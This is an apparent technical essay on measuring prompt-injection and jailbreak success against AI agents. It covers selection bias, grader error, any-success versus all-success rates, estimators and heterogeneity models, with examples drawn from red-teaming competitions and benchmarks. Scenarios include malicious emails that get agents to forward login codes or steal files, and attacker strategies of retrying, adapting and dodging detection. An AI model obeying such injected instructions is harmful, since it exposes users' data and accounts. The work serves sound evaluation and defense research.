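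Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are in a single turn, because the attackers knew so much. That is right as far as knowledge goes, but the rates also average good and bad attempts by people of very different skill, so a skilled attacker could do better. Fifty participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* puts more weight on what such events do best, finding the kinds of attack that determined people can invent and comparing models under the same pressure.

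### Why a successful payload does worse the second time

After the competition, the organisers reran 2,679 of the successful attacks, up to nine for each combination of model and scenario, on every model that could handle them. Because they chose only successful attacks, each one started with a record of one success in one counted attempt, or 100%. Many failed when rerun on the model where they had first succeeded. For attacks that had first succeeded on Claude and GPT models, the success rate on the same model was 50% or more, about the same as for Gemini 2.5 Pro and other less robust models.

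Nothing about the models has to change for this to happen. A payload enters the set because it worked once, and it may have worked because it is reliable or because it was lucky. Luck does not carry over to the next run. Suppose a tester knows nothing about a payload in advance and treats every success probability p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. One success in one trial makes each value more credible in proportion to p, so the probability density becomes 2p, and the expected success rate on the next run is:

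∫₀¹ p × 2p dp = 2/3

Even with this generous starting point, in which the average payload works half the time, the expected success rate on a rerun is only 67%. More generally, if success probabilities across payloads have mean μ and variance σ², payloads chosen because they succeeded once have an expected success rate of μ + σ²/μ on reruns. If all payloads are equally good, the variance is zero and the chosen payloads succeed at the same rate as the rest.

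The Arena results are far from that case. If every attack on Opus 4.5 had the same 0.5% chance of working, about one in 200 of the successful attacks would have worked again, but at least half did. So a small number of attacks must have been fairly reliable, while most had almost no chance. The reruns can't show how reliable any single attack was, because the organisers ran each one only once per model. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge this limit and recommend running each attack several times in future.

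The collection of successful attacks is also a fixed set, and its success rate depends on which attacks it includes. Gemini 2.5 Pro contributed 344 attacks and Opus 4.5 only 44, so most of the set consists of attacks that had succeeded against weaker models. On the full set, Gemini 2.5 Pro had an ASR of 45%, compared with 8.5% in the competition, and Opus 4.5 had 2.5%, compared with 0.5%. Each model was also retested on the attacks that had already succeeded against it. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, so a set of only those attacks would have produced much higher rates.

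Selection has a larger effect when a tester keeps the best of many payloads. Suppose 100 payloads each have a true success rate of 10%, and a tester tries each one ten times. There is a 72% chance that at least one will succeed four or more times. A report that the best payload "works 40% of the time" would overstate its true rate fourfold. A tester can avoid this by using one set of runs to choose the payload and a fresh set to measure it, as Hofer and colleagues did with their six evaluations after each search.

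Selection can also distort a comparison between models. Hofer and colleagues tested whether payloads built with direct access to a small Qwen model's weights carried over to other models, using only cases that had worked on the small model. In those cases, the task-specific payloads had an ASR of 61.3% on the small model and 24.7% on a larger Qwen model. Over all cases, their ASR on the small model was 23.0%. If the 61.3% includes the runs used to select the cases, part of the drop to 24.7% comes from selecting lucky runs and would also appear in a rerun against the small model.

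### Runs in which the agent never met the attack

An attack can fail because the agent read the payload and ignored it, or because the agent never saw it. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, which placed the payload in the output of an earlier or later tool call, counts these outcomes separately. The results for GPT-4o-mini, with 20 runs at each position, were as follows.

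| Tool call carrying the payload | Followed | Resisted | Never reached | ASR over all runs | ASR where the agent reached it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 6 | 2 | 60% | 67% |
| Second | 4 | 3 | 13 | 20% | 57% |
| Third | 2 | 5 | 13 | 10% | 29% |
| Fourth | 0 | 4 | 16 | 0% | 0% (of 4) |
| Fifth | 0 | 1 | 19 | 0% | 0% (of 1) |

The ASR fell by two thirds between the first and second positions because most agents had finished the task before reaching the payload. Among agents that did reach it, the rate hardly changed. The user tasks needed only three tool calls, so the zeros at the fourth and fifth positions rest on five encounters with the payload in 40 runs and provide almost no evidence about resistance. A tester who looked only at the ASR might conclude that the agent grows more careful as it works.

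The success rate among exposed agents gives a rough idea of how often the attack would succeed if the attacker put the payload where more agents would read it. However, the exposed runs are not a random sample, since an agent that makes unnecessary tool calls may also be more suggestible.

Non-exposure can also result from a fault in the test. In the benchmark that Shaw audited, the software inserted a payload only if a free-text field matched one of four fixed phrases. Otherwise it continued the run without the payload and gave no warning. As a result, 39 of the 43 payloads never reached the agent, but the benchmark still counted those runs as attacks. Missing payloads would normally lower the ASR, but many ordinary runs counted as successes because the scoring rule accepted any use of the target tool. An open model with a published ASR of 62.8% on this benchmark scored 0% after Shaw repaired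 both faults. That zero is better evidence than most because the agent's records show that it read the payload in 41 of the 43 attacks.

Shaw's replacement software will not start if the place for the payload doesn't exist, if the user's task would never lead the agent there, or if the attacker's goal requires a tool the agent lacks. It also saves every tool call so another person can check the exposure afterwards. AgentDojo, the test environment that Hofer and colleagues used, adds a positive control by giving the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary user request. If an agent cannot forward an email when its user asks, it will not do so for an attacker either, so its low ASR is a sign of incompetence.

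Testers need a rule for counting crashed runs. Suppose that in 100 attempts the agent forwards the login code 10 times and the software crashes 10 times before the outcome is clear. The success rate is 10% if crashes count as failures and about 11% if they are left out. Leaving them out is reasonable if something unrelated to the attack caused them, such as a network outage, and the tester can replace those runs. But the payload itself may cause a crash, for example by sending the agent into a loop until time runs out. If the cause is unknown, the success rate could be anywhere from 10%, if none of the crashed attempts would have succeeded, to 20%, if all of them would have.

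### When the grader is wrong

Graders make two kinds of mistake. Sensitivity is the share of real successes that the grader recognises, and specificity is the share of real failures that it correctly calls failures. If the true success rate is p, the rate the grader reports is on average:

reported rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Attacks on a robust agent nearly always fail, so even a grader that rarely mistakes a failure for a success can produce more false positives than true positives. For example, if an agent's true ASR is 0.5%, 10,000 attempts contain 50 successes and 9,950 failures. A grader with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity correctly labels 45 of the successes, but it also labels about 100 of the failures as successes. The measured ASR is then about 1.4%, nearly three times the true rate, and about two thirds of the counted successes are false.

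Hofer and colleagues measured this effect in the GPT-5-mini judge that steered their search by comparing its verdicts with AgentDojo's programmed checks, which inspect what the agent actually changed. The judge missed no successes, but many of the attacks it flagged had failed. Only 52.3% of flagged attacks were real successes on the small Qwen model and 29.4% on GPT-5, even though the judge's overall accuracy was much higher on GPT-5 (85.9% against 53.1%). The GPT-5 figures imply that the judge flagged about 20% of cases when about 6% had succeeded, so a tester who relied on its verdicts would have more than tripled the ASR. The judge was scoring the agent's apparent intent from its first response, and Hofer and colleagues did not use its verdicts for their published rates.

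If the grader's error rates are known, the tester can reverse the formula:

p = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this gives (0.01445 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1), or 0.5%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) traces the correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen and adds a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the error rates. Estimating those rates requires labelling a sample of runs by hand.

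At low success rates, that uncertainty can be larger than the estimate itself. Suppose the 99% specificity comes from 200 hand-labelled failures, two of which the grader flagged. By Lee and colleagues' variance formula, the corrected estimate of 0.5% has a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points, nearly all of it from those 200 labels. If the grader had flagged one of the 200, the corrected rate would be about 1.1%, and if it had flagged four, the corrected rate would be negative. The tester would need to label about 6,900 failures for the labels to add no more uncertainty than the 10,000 attempts do. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the problem is worse with a poor grader, because the correction's denominator shrinks towards zero as the grader's verdicts approach guesswork.

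Reading every flagged run takes less work and is more accurate. In the example, a person would read 145 runs, throw out the 100 false alarms and keep 45 confirmed successes, or 0.45% of attempts. The five missed successes leave a small error, which the tester can correct by dividing by the sensitivity. Reading the runs also reveals faults in the scenario and in the definition of success that no formula would reveal. In *I Think, Therefore I Attack*, people read all 1,200 transcripts, which is feasible at that size.

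Missed successes are harder to deal with. The five in the example are among 9,855 runs that the grader marked as unsuccessful, and a random sample of 300 of those runs would contain none of the five about 86% of the time. Running the grader on confirmed successes from other tests and counting how many it detects is more practical. If the grader reports no successes, there is no count to correct, and *Catching One in Five* (2026) concludes that such a result cannot bound the true rate without independent human labels.

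A grader also needs to be checked for false alarms, using runs without a payload. In *Silent Egress* (2026), the agent made no requests to the attacker's address in 120 runs with harmless pages. That is reassuring for a check as simple as whether a request went out, but a grader with a 1% false alarm rate would still have about a 30% chance of raising no alarms in 120 clean runs. If the true ASR were 0.5%, that grader would record about two false successes for every real one.

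### Whether success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many comparisons of attack success rates are unsound, and not only because of small samples. They require that the two rates represent quantities that make sense to compare, and that each test measure its own quantity accurately. Their examples are jailbreaks, in which a user tries to make a chat model answer a harmful request, but both requirements apply equally to agents.

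Their main example of the first condition is a study that reported a success rate of 89% for a new attack and 31% for an older one. The new attack got 392 responses to each request, from which a scoring model picked the most promising, while the older attack got one. A request with a 1% chance of success per response would succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time, so the gap between 89% and 31% could come entirely from the number of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues then sent harmful requests without a jailbreak to a Llama 2 model, 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In another study, the best of 17 jailbreaks had reached 88% on the same model with about 50 tries. The two tests used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but repetition clearly accounts for much of the jailbreaks' apparent success.

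The second condition can fail even if both tests use the same grader. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both have a true rate of 50% and a judge that is 80% accurate on each. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, it reports 60% for one and 46% for the other. They also cite a published case where the choice of judge reversed the order of two models. A rule-based judge gave Claude Haiku 24% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40%, while a ChatGPT judge gave them 64% and 36%. A tester who corrects for grader error therefore needs labelled runs from each model, unless there is good evidence that the grader's error rates are the same across models.

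Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, accepts these criticisms but rejects the conclusion that safety tests are close to worthless. She argues that a measured rate describes a specific combination of model, attack procedure, scoring rule, assumed attacker and sampling method, and can still support a specific claim about that combination. The strength of the evidence depends on how well the procedure separates vulnerable systems from acceptable ones. If an attack succeeds against 90% of vulnerable systems and 10% of acceptable ones, a single failure is nine times as likely with an acceptable system as with a vulnerable one. If it succeeds against 90% of vulnerable systems and 85% of acceptable ones, a failure is only 1.5 times as likely. The success rate against vulnerable systems therefore cannot show by itself how strongly a failed attack indicates that a system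 is acceptable.

The two positions differ mainly in emphasis. Chouldechova and colleagues don't call the tests worthless, and they exempt work that only sets out to show that a failure is possible. Kaur's calculation requires the attack's success rate against acceptable systems, which testers rarely know, and her figures are illustrations. Both would have testers state the full procedure before drawing any conclusion from the measured rate.

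By these standards, comparisons within the Arena are stronger than those between the Arena and another test. Most of its models faced the same scenarios and judges, participants did not know which model they were attacking, and most models had between 130 and 160 attackers. However, three models could not process images and skipped the eight scenarios in which the agent operates a screen. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an ASR of 16.2% on those eight. A fair comparison with the three models would use only the 29 scenarios they attempted. GPT-5.1 joined for the second of the two main rounds, so a fair comparison with it would use only that round's results.

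## Choosing between average, any-success and all-success rates

Once a tester has decided what counts as an attempt and a success, the same results can still support very different headline figures. If the malicious email works in 20% of attempts, it works at least once in 67% of series of five attempts and all five times in 0.03% of them. For a scenario with success probability p and independent attempts, the three rates are:

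average = p

any-success at k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

all-success at k = pᵏ

When there are several scenarios, the tester calculates the rate for each one and then takes the mean. The three rates are equal at k = 1.

The average suits questions about expected losses. If a company's agents open 10,000 such emails a year and each hijacking costs $50, a 20% average means an expected 2,000 hijackings and $100,000 in losses. These totals hold even if the attempts influence one another, because the expected total is always the sum of the expected values for each attempt.

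The any-success rate fits cases where an attacker can retry and needs only one success. For example, an attacker who emails an agent to get a login code succeeds if the agent forwards the code once, even if it ignored many earlier emails.

The all-success rate measures how dependable an attack is. It matters to an attacker whose plan needs the agent to obey five days in a row, or to a security team that wants a demonstration it can repeat for the developers.

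### Whose successes the rate counts

For the defender, "all" means that the agent resists every attempt. The probability of this over five attempts is 0.8⁵, or 32.8%, which is one minus the any-success rate. The attacker's all-success rate is 0.03%, which is one minus the probability that the agent resists at least once. A report that gives a figure for "all five attempts" without naming the side could therefore mean either 32.8% or 0.03%.

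Recent benchmarks count either safe or unsafe outcomes across repeated runs. *BARC-Bench* (2026), which gives agents ordinary requests that could lead to harm, runs each task five times and reports "safety pass^5", the share of tasks with no violation in any run. An agent passes a run if it finishes the task safely or stops to ask the user. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) reports Fail@k, the share of test configurations with at least one unsafe completion in k runs. On the same runs and with the same definition of harm, the two figures would add up to 100%.

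*DUMA-Bench* (2026), a security benchmark for agents, uses ASR (lower is better) as its main metric and adds pass^k (higher is better) to measure the agent's reliability. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) defines an "attack resistance rate" as the share of scenarios in which the attack failed, and ASR as 100% minus that share. If an attack counts as failed only when every candidate payload fails, this ASR is an any-success rate.

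### From code generation to attack tests

The any-success rate entered language-model testing as pass@k, a measure of how well models write programs. Kulal and others used it in 2019, and *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) applied it to Codex, an OpenAI model that writes Python functions. A problem counts as solved if at least one of k samples passes its unit tests. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 problems with one sample each and 70.2% with 100 samples each. The measure suits code because a programmer with good tests can keep the sample that works and discard the rest. An attacker is in much the same position, since receiving the login code shows which attempt worked.

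Every failure by a customer-service agent affects a customer, so *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, the probability that all k trials of a task succeed. The agents handled returns and flight changes for a simulated user, and a program compared the final database with the correct one. GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single trials on the retail tasks, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. Yao and colleagues associate pass@k with discovering a solution and pass^k with reliability.

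Some current benchmarks report all three rates. *E-Bench* (2026) tests agents on multi-step work in software products. Over three runs, the model Kimi-K3 averaged 73.8%, solving 87.6% of tasks at least once and 58.8% every time. *SEATauBench* (2026) measures consistency by dividing pass^3 by the average. For Kimi-K3's results on *E-Bench*, that ratio is 0.80, so after one success on a randomly chosen task, the next two runs would both succeed about 80% of the time. In an attack test, the ratio estimates how often an attack that has just worked would work twice more. With two runs instead of three, it equals μ + σ²/μ, the expected success rate when an attack that has just worked is run again.

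Testers of attacks have given these rates several names.

| Name | Used by | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| ASR@N | Feng and colleagues | Attacker's any-success rate |
| Success@N | Hofer and colleagues | Attacker's any-success rate |
| Top 1 of K | Chouldechova and colleagues | Attacker's any-success rate |
| Fail@k | *BLINDSPOT* | Any unsafe completion in k runs |
| Safety pass^k | *BARC-Bench* | No violation in any of k runs |
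| pass^k | Yao and colleagues | Agent completes its own task in all k runs |

"Top-1" is especially ambiguous. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that some papers use it for the share of goals that at least one payload achieves, and others for the success rate of the single best payload over all goals. If three payloads each always work on a different third of the goals and fail on the rest, the result is 100% by the first definition and 33% by the second.

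### Estimating the rates from a set of attempts

A tester could estimate the any-success rate at 10 by making exactly ten attempts per scenario and checking whether any succeeded. Each scenario then scores either 0% or 100%, so the estimate varies a lot between tests. Chen and colleagues reduced this variation by drawing 200 samples per problem to estimate pass@k for values of k up to 100.

Suppose the tester makes n independent attempts and c of them succeed. Every group of k attempts chosen from the n is a fair sample of k attempts, so the tester can average over all possible groups. There are C(n, k) = n! / (k! (n − k)!) such groups. Of these, C(n − c, k) contain only failures and C(c, k) contain only successes. The estimates are therefore:

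any-success at k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

all-success at k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Before the test, each group of k trials has probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ of containing at least one success and probability pᵏ of containing only successes. The averages over all groups have the same expected values, even though the groups overlap, so the estimates are unbiased, meaning they would equal the true rates on average over many repeated tests. Chen and colleagues published the formula for the any-success rate, and Yao and colleagues gave formulas for both the any-success and all-success rates.

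If 5 of 25 attempts succeed, the simplest estimates of the any-success and all-success rates over k attempts come from substituting the observed rate of 0.2 for p in 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pᵏ, respectively. These estimates differ from the unbiased ones.

| Rate | Unbiased estimate | Plugging in 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Any-success at 10 | 94.3% | 89.3% |
| All-success at 2 | 3.3% | 4.0% |

The difference comes from counting the same attempt more than once. The chance of drawing two successes from the 25 attempts is 5/25 × 4/24, or 3.3%, because the first draw removes one success. Plugging in 0.2 gives 5/25 × 5/25, or 4%, as though the tester had put the first attempt back before drawing again. For any-success at 10, the chance of drawing ten failures is 20/25 × 19/24 × … × 11/16, or 5.7%. With the plug-in calculation, the share of failures stays at 80% for every draw, and the result is 10.7%.

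The unbiased estimate is correct on average, but in a single test it can be further from the truth than the plug-in figure. If the email's true success rate is 0.2, the true any-success rate at 10 is 89.3%, which the plug-in figure matches exactly, while the unbiased estimate is 94.3%. But other tests of the same agent would produce 2 or 8 successes instead of 5. Over many tests of 25 attempts, the plug-in figure averages 84.2%, about five points too low, while the unbiased estimate averages 89.3%. For all-success at 2, the plug-in figure averages 4.6%, and the true rate is 4%.

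Chen and colleagues found that the plug-in calculation still gives too low a result when n is more than five times k, and that its result can rise as the number of samples grows. A tester who used it could therefore make an agent look more vulnerable just by collecting more samples.

The value of k cannot exceed n, because 25 attempts contain no group of 30. No other formula gives an unbiased estimate for a larger k, because the expected value of any estimate based on n attempts is a polynomial in p of degree at most n, while 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ has degree k. To estimate the rate for k above n, the tester has to run more attempts or assume a statistical model.

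The estimates also become crude as k approaches n. Only 20 of the 25 attempts failed, so every group of 21 or more must include a success, which makes the estimated any-success rate 100%. Similarly, with only five successes, the estimated all-success rate is zero at k = 6, although the true rate may be slightly higher.

Both formulas require that the order of attempts doesn't matter. They don't apply when an attacker revises the payload after each response. In that case, the any-success rate at k is the share of campaigns that succeed within k attempts.

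### When the ranking of two agents reverses

An agent with a lower average attack success rate can have a higher any-success rate. Suppose Agent A always obeys a malicious email in 10% of scenarios and never in the other 90%. Agent B obeys it 3% of the time in every scenario.

| Rate | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 10% | 3% |
| Any-success at 10 | 10% | 26.3% |
| Any-success at 50 | 10% | 78.2% |
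| All-success at 3 | 10% | 0.003% |

If an attacker sends one email to each of 1,000 users, Agent A is hijacked about 100 times and Agent B about 30. But if the attacker picks one user and keeps trying, Agent B is more vulnerable from the fourth attempt on. The agents also need different remedies, because Agent A fails in a few situations that the developer can find and fix, while Agent B is slightly vulnerable in every situation.

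*BrowseSafe++* (2026), a test of prompt injection against browser agents, found a similar reversal. The original injections succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5 in 2.05% of 1,024 tasks and against GPT-5.5 in 0.49%. When the attacker had up to 64 attempts per task and could revise the injection, the rates were 30.66% for Sonnet 5 and 65.23% for GPT-5.5. Because the attacks also improved, repetition alone may not explain the reversal. A buyer who compared the two agents only on the original injections would have chosen GPT-5.5, the agent that was more vulnerable to a persistent attacker.

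Which of two attacks has the higher success rate can also depend on the number of attempts. Feng and colleagues found that, on GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that randomly changes the text of a request succeeded less often than another attack when each had one attempt, but more often when each had 15.

Sampling temperature can also affect the rates differently. When Chouldechova and colleagues drew 49 responses to each harmful request from Llama 2 models, the average success rate stayed at about 20% across most settings. The any-success rate rose with temperature because more requests went from almost no chance of working to a small chance. Chen and colleagues saw a related effect in code generation, where one small model did best at a temperature of 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A tester who reports an any-success rate therefore needs to use the deployed agent's temperature, even if the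 average seems not to depend on it.

### How dependable a single payload is

An average success rate over many payloads gives little idea of whether any one of them works reliably. Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, tested this by having GPT-4o write 384 attacks on a simulated application and running each attack 50 times word for word. GPT-4o also served as the target and the judge. Most of the attacks had success rates near zero, but a smaller group succeeded much more often. Because one model filled all three roles, the distribution may differ for other systems.

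Freenor and colleagues argue that a single try often misclassifies an attack. For example, if one payload works 30% of the time and another 70%, trying each once gives the same result for both in 42% of cases and ranks the weaker one higher in 9%. Fifty tries of each would almost always rank them correctly.

Every repeat uses up an attempt that the attacker could have made with a new payload. In the earlier example, the attacker has ten emails, one of which works half the time while the others never work. If the attacker picks one email at random and sends it ten times, about 10% of campaigns succeed at least once, compared with 50% if the attacker sends each email once.

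If sending a new email takes no more resources than repeating one, an attacker who needs only one success and cannot tell which emails are more likely to work does at least as well by trying different emails as by repeating one. Freenor and colleagues suggest that repetition may be better for exploiting a specific vulnerability. Repetition also helps an attacker find a payload worth using on other targets later.

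### How many attempts to assume

The right k depends on how many attempts a real attacker could make. Feng and colleagues argue that attackers can automate thousands of attempts in parallel, so the success rate at large N measures risk better than the rate at one attempt. That is reasonable for a chat model, where the attacker is the user and sees every reply.

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker may have far fewer chances. If an agent reads the mailbox once a day and the company usually blocks a hostile sender within a month, the attacker gets about 30 attempts, however cheap each email is. When attempts are expensive, the attacker is also limited to the number the budget can cover, which is the budget divided by the cost per attempt. The k to use is the smaller of these two limits.

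An attacker with a private copy of the agent can test payloads on it as often as the budget allows, then send only the best one to the real target. The measure of the damage is then the best payload's average success rate in fresh runs, not the any-success rate across the private tests.

The risk of detection also limits an attacker's attempts. *I Think, Therefore I Attack* recorded whether the agent mentioned the suspicious content in its final answer, so its 50 repeats can also provide an estimate of the chance of detection per attempt. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, fails and alerts the user with probability d, and otherwise fails unnoticed. If the first alert ends the campaign, the probability of success within k attempts is:

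p / (p + d) × [1 − (1 − p − d)ᵏ]

For p = 2% and d = 8%, the chance that an attack succeeds before it is detected is 13% after ten attempts and 20%, its upper limit, after a hundred. Without detection, the figures would be 18% and 87%. The lower figures apply only if someone reads the warning and blocks the attack. If the attacker can start again from another address, one alert doesn't end the campaign.

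The number of deployed agents also matters. Suppose an attacker sends one email to 10,000 agents, each with an independent 0.1% chance of obeying it. About ten will obey, and the chance that at least one does is over 99.99%. If each hijacked agent exposes only its own user's mail, the average success rate is enough to estimate the damage. If a single hijacked agent gives access to the whole company's network, the any-success rate over all 10,000 agents is the one to use.

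### The objection to a large k

A fair objection to any-success rates is that a large enough k makes almost every agent look broken. In Chouldechova and colleagues' example, a 1% chance of success per attempt becomes 98% over 392 attempts. Suppose attacks succeed 1% of the time against one agent and 0.5% of the time against another. Over 1,000 attempts, both agents have a more than 99% chance of being compromised, so the any-success rate shows only that an attack is possible, even though the first agent is twice as vulnerable per attempt.

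Grading errors accumulate in the same way. If a grader wrongly reports a success in 1% of failed attempts, an agent that never obeys the attacker will appear to have an any-success rate of 63% at 100 attempts. The tester has to confirm at least one success in each scenario before counting it as broken.

In practice, agents can still differ after many attempts. In *BrowseSafe++*, success rates with up to 64 adaptive attempts ranged from 30.66% for Sonnet 5 to 95.41% for the most vulnerable of the seven agents. The type of goal also mattered. When the attacker had to change something in an application, not just influence the agent's answer, the rate was 7.90% for Sonnet 5 and 28.52% for GPT-5.5. A large k can therefore still be useful, but a tester who reports only one value of k may choose one at which the agents happen to look alike, or one that favours a particular agent.

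Reporting the rate at several values of k avoids this problem, as does reporting how many attempts the attacker needs for an even chance of success. If every attempt has the same probability p of succeeding, that number is ln 0.5 / ln(1 − p), rounded up, which is 69 attempts for the agent at 1% and 139 for the agent at 0.5%.

*IterInject* (2026) also reports the average attempt on which an attack first succeeded. Attacks succeeded in 237 of 248 cases against DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on average at attempt 1.62, and in 86 of 248 against GLM-5.1, on average at attempt 6.21. These averages exclude cases in which the attack never succeeded, so the GLM-5.1 figure greatly understates how many attempts an attacker should expect to need. A median over all 248 cases would include them. It would fall within the attempt limit for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but for GLM-5.1 the tester could report only that it lies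 beyond the limit, because the attack never succeeded in 65% of cases.

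## Why success over many attempts cannot be calculated from the average

Putting the average success rate p into the formula 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ usually overstates the chance of at least one success in k attempts. CAISI tested an agent built on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with five attack goals, which ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing and deleting the user's largest files. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt at each attack, and the average chance of at least one success rose to 80% with 25 attempts at each.

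CAISI found an average success rate of 57% for one attempt and 80% for 25. If every attempt had a 57% chance of success, the probability of 25 failures in a row would be 0.43²⁵, or less than one in a billion, so the rate after 25 attempts would be almost exactly 100%. The measured rate was lower because of heterogeneity, meaning differences in the true success probability. Some goals succeeded well over 57% of the time and others far less often. Getting the agent to run a malicious script usually worked, for example, while stealing files seldom did. Extra attempts add little where the attack nearly always works the first time or has almost no chance of working. If the attack never worked in 20% of situations and worked 71% of the time in the rest, the average would be 57% for one attempt and 80% for 25, the same as CAISI's results.

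The same check can be done for Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. The software developer Simon Willison gives the same chart's figures for two competing models. In the table, the "if uniform" columns give the formula's predictions if every scenario had the average success rate.

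| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 10, if uniform | 100 attempts | 100, if uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 38.2% | 63.0% | 99.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 60.7% | 73.7% | 92.0% | over 99.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.6% | 58.2% | 74.0% | 87.8% | over 99.9% |

For Opus 4.5, the formula overestimates the attack success rate by less than five percentage points at ten attempts but by 36 points at a hundred. It predicts that fewer than 1% of cases would withstand a hundred attempts, but 37% did. The attacks were unusually strong. According to the system card (a technical report from the model's developer, Anthropic), Gray Swan chose attacks from its competition that had worked on several models.

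### The average gives a ceiling

The formula always errs in the same direction, as a short proof shows. Let p₁ to pₘ be the success probabilities in m scenarios, and let μ be their mean. If attempts are independent, all k attempts in scenario i fail with probability (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ. The average any-success rate across scenarios is therefore one minus the mean of these probabilities.

The function (1 − p)ᵏ is convex, which means that its graph curves upwards and a straight line between any two of its points never passes below it. Its second derivative, k(k − 1)(1 − p)ᵏ⁻², is never negative for p between 0 and 1. Jensen's inequality states that the mean of a convex function is at least as large as the function of the mean:

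(1/m) Σᵢ (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ ≥ (1 − μ)ᵏ

Subtracting both sides from 1 reverses the inequality:

any-success at k ≤ 1 − (1 − μ)ᵏ

For two or more attempts, applying the formula to the mean success probability gives the true rate only if every scenario has the same probability. With one scenario at 0% and another at 20%, the mean is 10%, and the formula gives 65.1% for ten attempts. But over ten attempts the first scenario stays at 0% and the second reaches 89.3%, so the true rate is their average, 44.6%.

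At k = 2, the gap between the ceiling and the true rate is exactly σ², the variance of the success probabilities across scenarios. At larger k, the gap depends on the whole shape of the distribution, so the mean and variance are not enough to calculate it.

The any-success rate also has a lower bound of μ, because more attempts can never reduce it. It equals μ at every k if the attack always works in some scenarios and never in the others. For Opus 4.5, an average of 4.7% is therefore compatible with an any-success rate anywhere from 4.7% to 99.2% at a hundred attempts.

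A measurement at a larger k narrows the range. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives rates for Claude Opus 5 of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% for 15, where the uniform formula would give 3.0% for 15. To get a ceiling for 1,500 attempts, a tester can treat each block of 15 as one large attempt with a 2.0% chance of success and apply the same proof to 100 blocks. This gives 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%, compared with 95% from the single-attempt average. The floor is 2.0%, so if attempts are independent, the published figures show only that the rate at 1,500 attempts is between 2% and 87%.

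For the all-success rate, the error is in the opposite direction. The function pᵏ is also convex, so the mean of pᵏ is at least μᵏ. Raising the average to the power of k therefore usually underestimates how dependable the attack is.

### When the true rate can exceed the ceiling

The ceiling applies to the average over scenarios, and individual scenarios can be far above it. In the example with scenarios at 0% and 20%, an attack on the second succeeds within ten attempts 89% of the time, compared with the ceiling of 65%. An attacker who knows which scenario is weak will choose that one. If it is also the one that lets the attacker run a malicious script, the average is a poor measure of the damage.

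An attacker who revises the payload can also exceed the ceiling for independent attempts, because later attempts may be more likely to succeed than the first. In *BrowseSafe++*, the original injections succeeded against GPT-5.5 0.49% of the time, which would give at most 27% over 64 independent attempts, but adaptive attackers reached 65%. Differences between scenarios can still keep the rate below the ceiling when the attacker adapts. Anthropic reports that an adaptive attacking tool succeeded against Opus 4.5 with extended thinking in coding tasks 0.3% of the time with one attempt and 10.0% with 200, compared with a ceiling of 45% for 200 independent attempts.

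The formula is exact when an attacker picks a new scenario at random for every attempt. Each attempt then has the average chance μ of succeeding, and the probability of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − μ)ᵏ. This applies to an attacker who sends one email to each of a hundred randomly chosen users, but not to one who sends a hundred emails to the same user.

Differences between payloads have the same effect. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) sampled a small Qwen model twice on each of 174 prompts containing an injected tool call, and estimates a 99.6% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. If the attacker sends one prompt ten times, the estimate falls to 93.6%, with an uncertainty range of 82.2% to 98.9%.

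### Modelling the differences between scenarios

To go beyond a ceiling and a floor, the tester has to describe how success probabilities vary between scenarios. A common choice is the beta distribution, which covers the values from 0 to 1 and has two parameters, α and β. Its density at p is:

f(p) = p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1) / B(α, β)

The constant B(α, β) makes the total probability 1. It equals Γ(α)Γ(β)/Γ(α + β), where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial so that Γ(n) = (n − 1)! for positive whole numbers n. The mean of the distribution is α/(α + β). When α is below 1, the density rises steeply as the success probability approaches zero, so many scenarios are nearly immune to attack.

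In the beta-binomial model, each scenario draws its own p from this distribution and keeps it for all its attempts. The probability that N attempts all fail is the average of (1 − p)^N over the distribution. Multiplying the density by (1 − p)^N only raises the exponent of (1 − p) from β − 1 to β + N − 1, so the integral is another beta function:

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^N f(p) dp = B(α, β + N) / B(α, β) = [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × [Γ(β + N) / Γ(α + β + N)]

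When N is large, the last fraction is close to N^(−α). This gives the law that Feng and colleagues derive for the any-success rate:

any-success at N ≈ 1 − Γ(α + β)/Γ(β) × N^(−α)

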